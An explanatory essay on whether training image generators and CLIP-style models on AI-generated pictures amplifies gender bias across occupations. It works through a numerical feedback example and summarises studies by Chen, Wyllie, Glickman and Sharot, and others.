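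The effect of generated images on gender bias for a job depends more on their share of the pictures captioned with the job's name than on their total number. A few thousand generated images would hardly change the mix of pictures captioned "doctor", but they could outnumber the photographs captioned "lapidary" (a gem cutter).

LAION-5B can't contain pictures from Stable Diffusion, which was trained on it, but more recent crawls can, and a CLIP filter might even favour them. Early versions of Stable Diffusion used CLIP's text encoder, so a picture published with its prompt as alt text would probably get a high matching score.

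Developers can try to keep generated material out of training data. Google researchers, for example, began watermarking their translation model's output so that they could avoid training on it (Taori and Hashimoto, *Data Feedback Loops*, 2022). Developers can also add generated material deliberately, as Stability AI did with the synthetic data for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, so generated pictures can enter training data without first appearing on the web.

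### When feedback would increase bias

If a share a of the engineer pictures in a new training set is generated, the share of women in the set is

women's share = (1 − a) × share in photographs + a × share in generated pictures

Training image generators on the output of earlier generators increases gender bias only if the generators exaggerate the bias in their training data. If they copy the proportions in that data, the bias stays the same however many times the cycle repeats. For example, if women are 20% of the engineers in photographs and each generator halves the share of women in its training data, women will be 10% of the engineers drawn by the first generator and 5% of those drawn by a second generator trained only on those images.

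| Generated pictures in each new training set | Women in the first new set | Women after many cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 18% | 17.8% |
| 50% | 15% | 13.3% |
| 100% | 10% | close to 0% |

Even with a generator this biased, the photographs limit how far the share can fall. *Data Feedback Loops* reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for models that learn from their own predictions. Feedback is more stable when people supply more of the labels and when the model is better calibrated, which here means its predictions match the proportions in the data more closely.

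Not every image generator exaggerates the imbalances in its training data. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) trained small diffusion models on pictures of digits, 90% of them sixes and 10% nines. The output of a model with two encoding blocks, the layers that compress the picture, nearly matched those proportions. Models with more blocks tended to produce a higher share of sixes than the training data contained. Seshadri and colleagues' results suggest that early versions of Stable Diffusion may have exaggerated imbalances only slightly.

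### One round of training on generated pictures

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, tested a single cycle of training on generated images. They used the captions from about 2.8 million image-text pairs in Conceptual Captions as prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then replaced between 20% and 100% of the original images with generated ones and trained an open version of CLIP on each resulting dataset.

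Gender bias did not consistently increase as the share of generated images rose. The team tested how often the model found the right picture for a caption. The gap between pictures of women and men shrank on Conceptual Captions and went up and down without a clear trend on COCO.

The team also trained two captioning models on COCO, with similarly mixed results. One model made fewer gender mistakes when trained only on generated images than when trained only on originals (4.1% of captions instead of 5.0%), while the other made more (13.2% instead of 11.0%). Some other biases grew. For example, the gap between age groups widened in the test of finding pictures.

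Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why gender bias didn't increase. The original datasets were already unbalanced, so adding biased generated pictures may not have changed them much. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also tended to blur faces when it drew several people, so the new model had less to learn about gender from those pictures. Chen and colleagues warn developers not to treat the blurring as a safeguard. Better generators may draw clear faces.

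The prompts used in the experiment may be a third reason. A caption such as "senior man with a mustache" specifies a gender, and Seshadri and colleagues found very little amplification when they used training captions as prompts. People who publish generated pictures may have asked only for "an engineer", which could make their pictures much more skewed than the experiment's.

The experiment also used about 1/130 as much data as the original CLIP, and none of its tests measured whether a model linked women or men to particular occupations.

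### Many rounds without photographs

Wyllie and colleagues trained chains of image generators, each generator learning only from pictures made by the previous one. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the smaller gender group's share of the generated faces fell to 0% within ten generations. That group was probably men, because women are about 58% of the people in CelebA. If so, the repeated training increased the share of whichever gender was already more common, which would be men in pictures of engineers and women in pictures of nurses.

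On FairFace, which has similar numbers of women and men, the gender balance stayed stable even as the pictures got worse. This fits the idea that feedback exaggerates an existing majority, although Wyllie and colleagues warn that it is hard to predict which group will dominate.

Within five generations, classifiers trained on the generated faces did no better than chance. A developer would probably notice such a decline and stop using the data well before one gender disappeared.

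Wyllie and colleagues describe their set-up as a worst case. In tests with coloured digits, the decline was much slower when half of the training data were real. Selecting training examples so that the groups were more equally represented also helped preserve the smaller groups, but it requires each picture to be labelled by group.

The two studies' results differ mainly because Chen and colleagues stopped after one cycle, while Wyllie and colleagues let errors build up over many. In the earlier example with no photographs, women are 10% of the engineers after one cycle but about 0.02% after ten. The studies also measured different things. Wyllie and colleagues counted the women and men a generator drew, while Chen and colleagues tested how well other models handled pictures of each gender. A generator could draw fewer and fewer women without greatly changing the results of those tests.

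Repeatedly adding generated images to training data doesn't always increase bias, however. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) tested this on image classifiers and found that whether bias rose or fell depended on the dataset, the classifier's design and the quality of the generator.

The Gender Equity Policy Institute's claim is therefore too general for image models. Feedback can increase bias, and can increase it severely when models learn almost entirely from earlier models' output, but Chen and colleagues found that this doesn't always happen. The examples in the institute's summary, such as a lender that overcharged women, are of biased decisions, not of models that became more biased by training on other models' output. A direct test for occupations would be to train several generations of image generators on realistic mixtures of photographs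 and generated images, then count the women and men in their images of each job.

### Feedback through people

Generated pictures could also affect later models by changing what people believe and therefore which pictures they publish. In Walsh's article, Guilbeault says biased beliefs about women's ages could become "a self-fulfilling prophecy".

Glickman and Sharot demonstrated part of such a loop with a different kind of judgement. People looked at groups of 12 faces and judged whether they were more happy or more sad on average. They tended slightly towards "sad". A neural network trained on 5,000 of these answers said "sad" 65% of the time. When other people saw the network's answers, their own judgements gradually became more biased. People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no such change.

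This may be partly because people trusted the network more than they trusted other people. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the network disagreed with them, compared with 11% when another person did.

People's beliefs about who does a job may affect which pictures of workers they publish. Kay and colleagues found that people tend to choose a picture that matches the majority gender in a job, so someone who comes to think of financial managers as men might put more pictures of men on a company's website. None of these experiments tracked which pictures participants later published.
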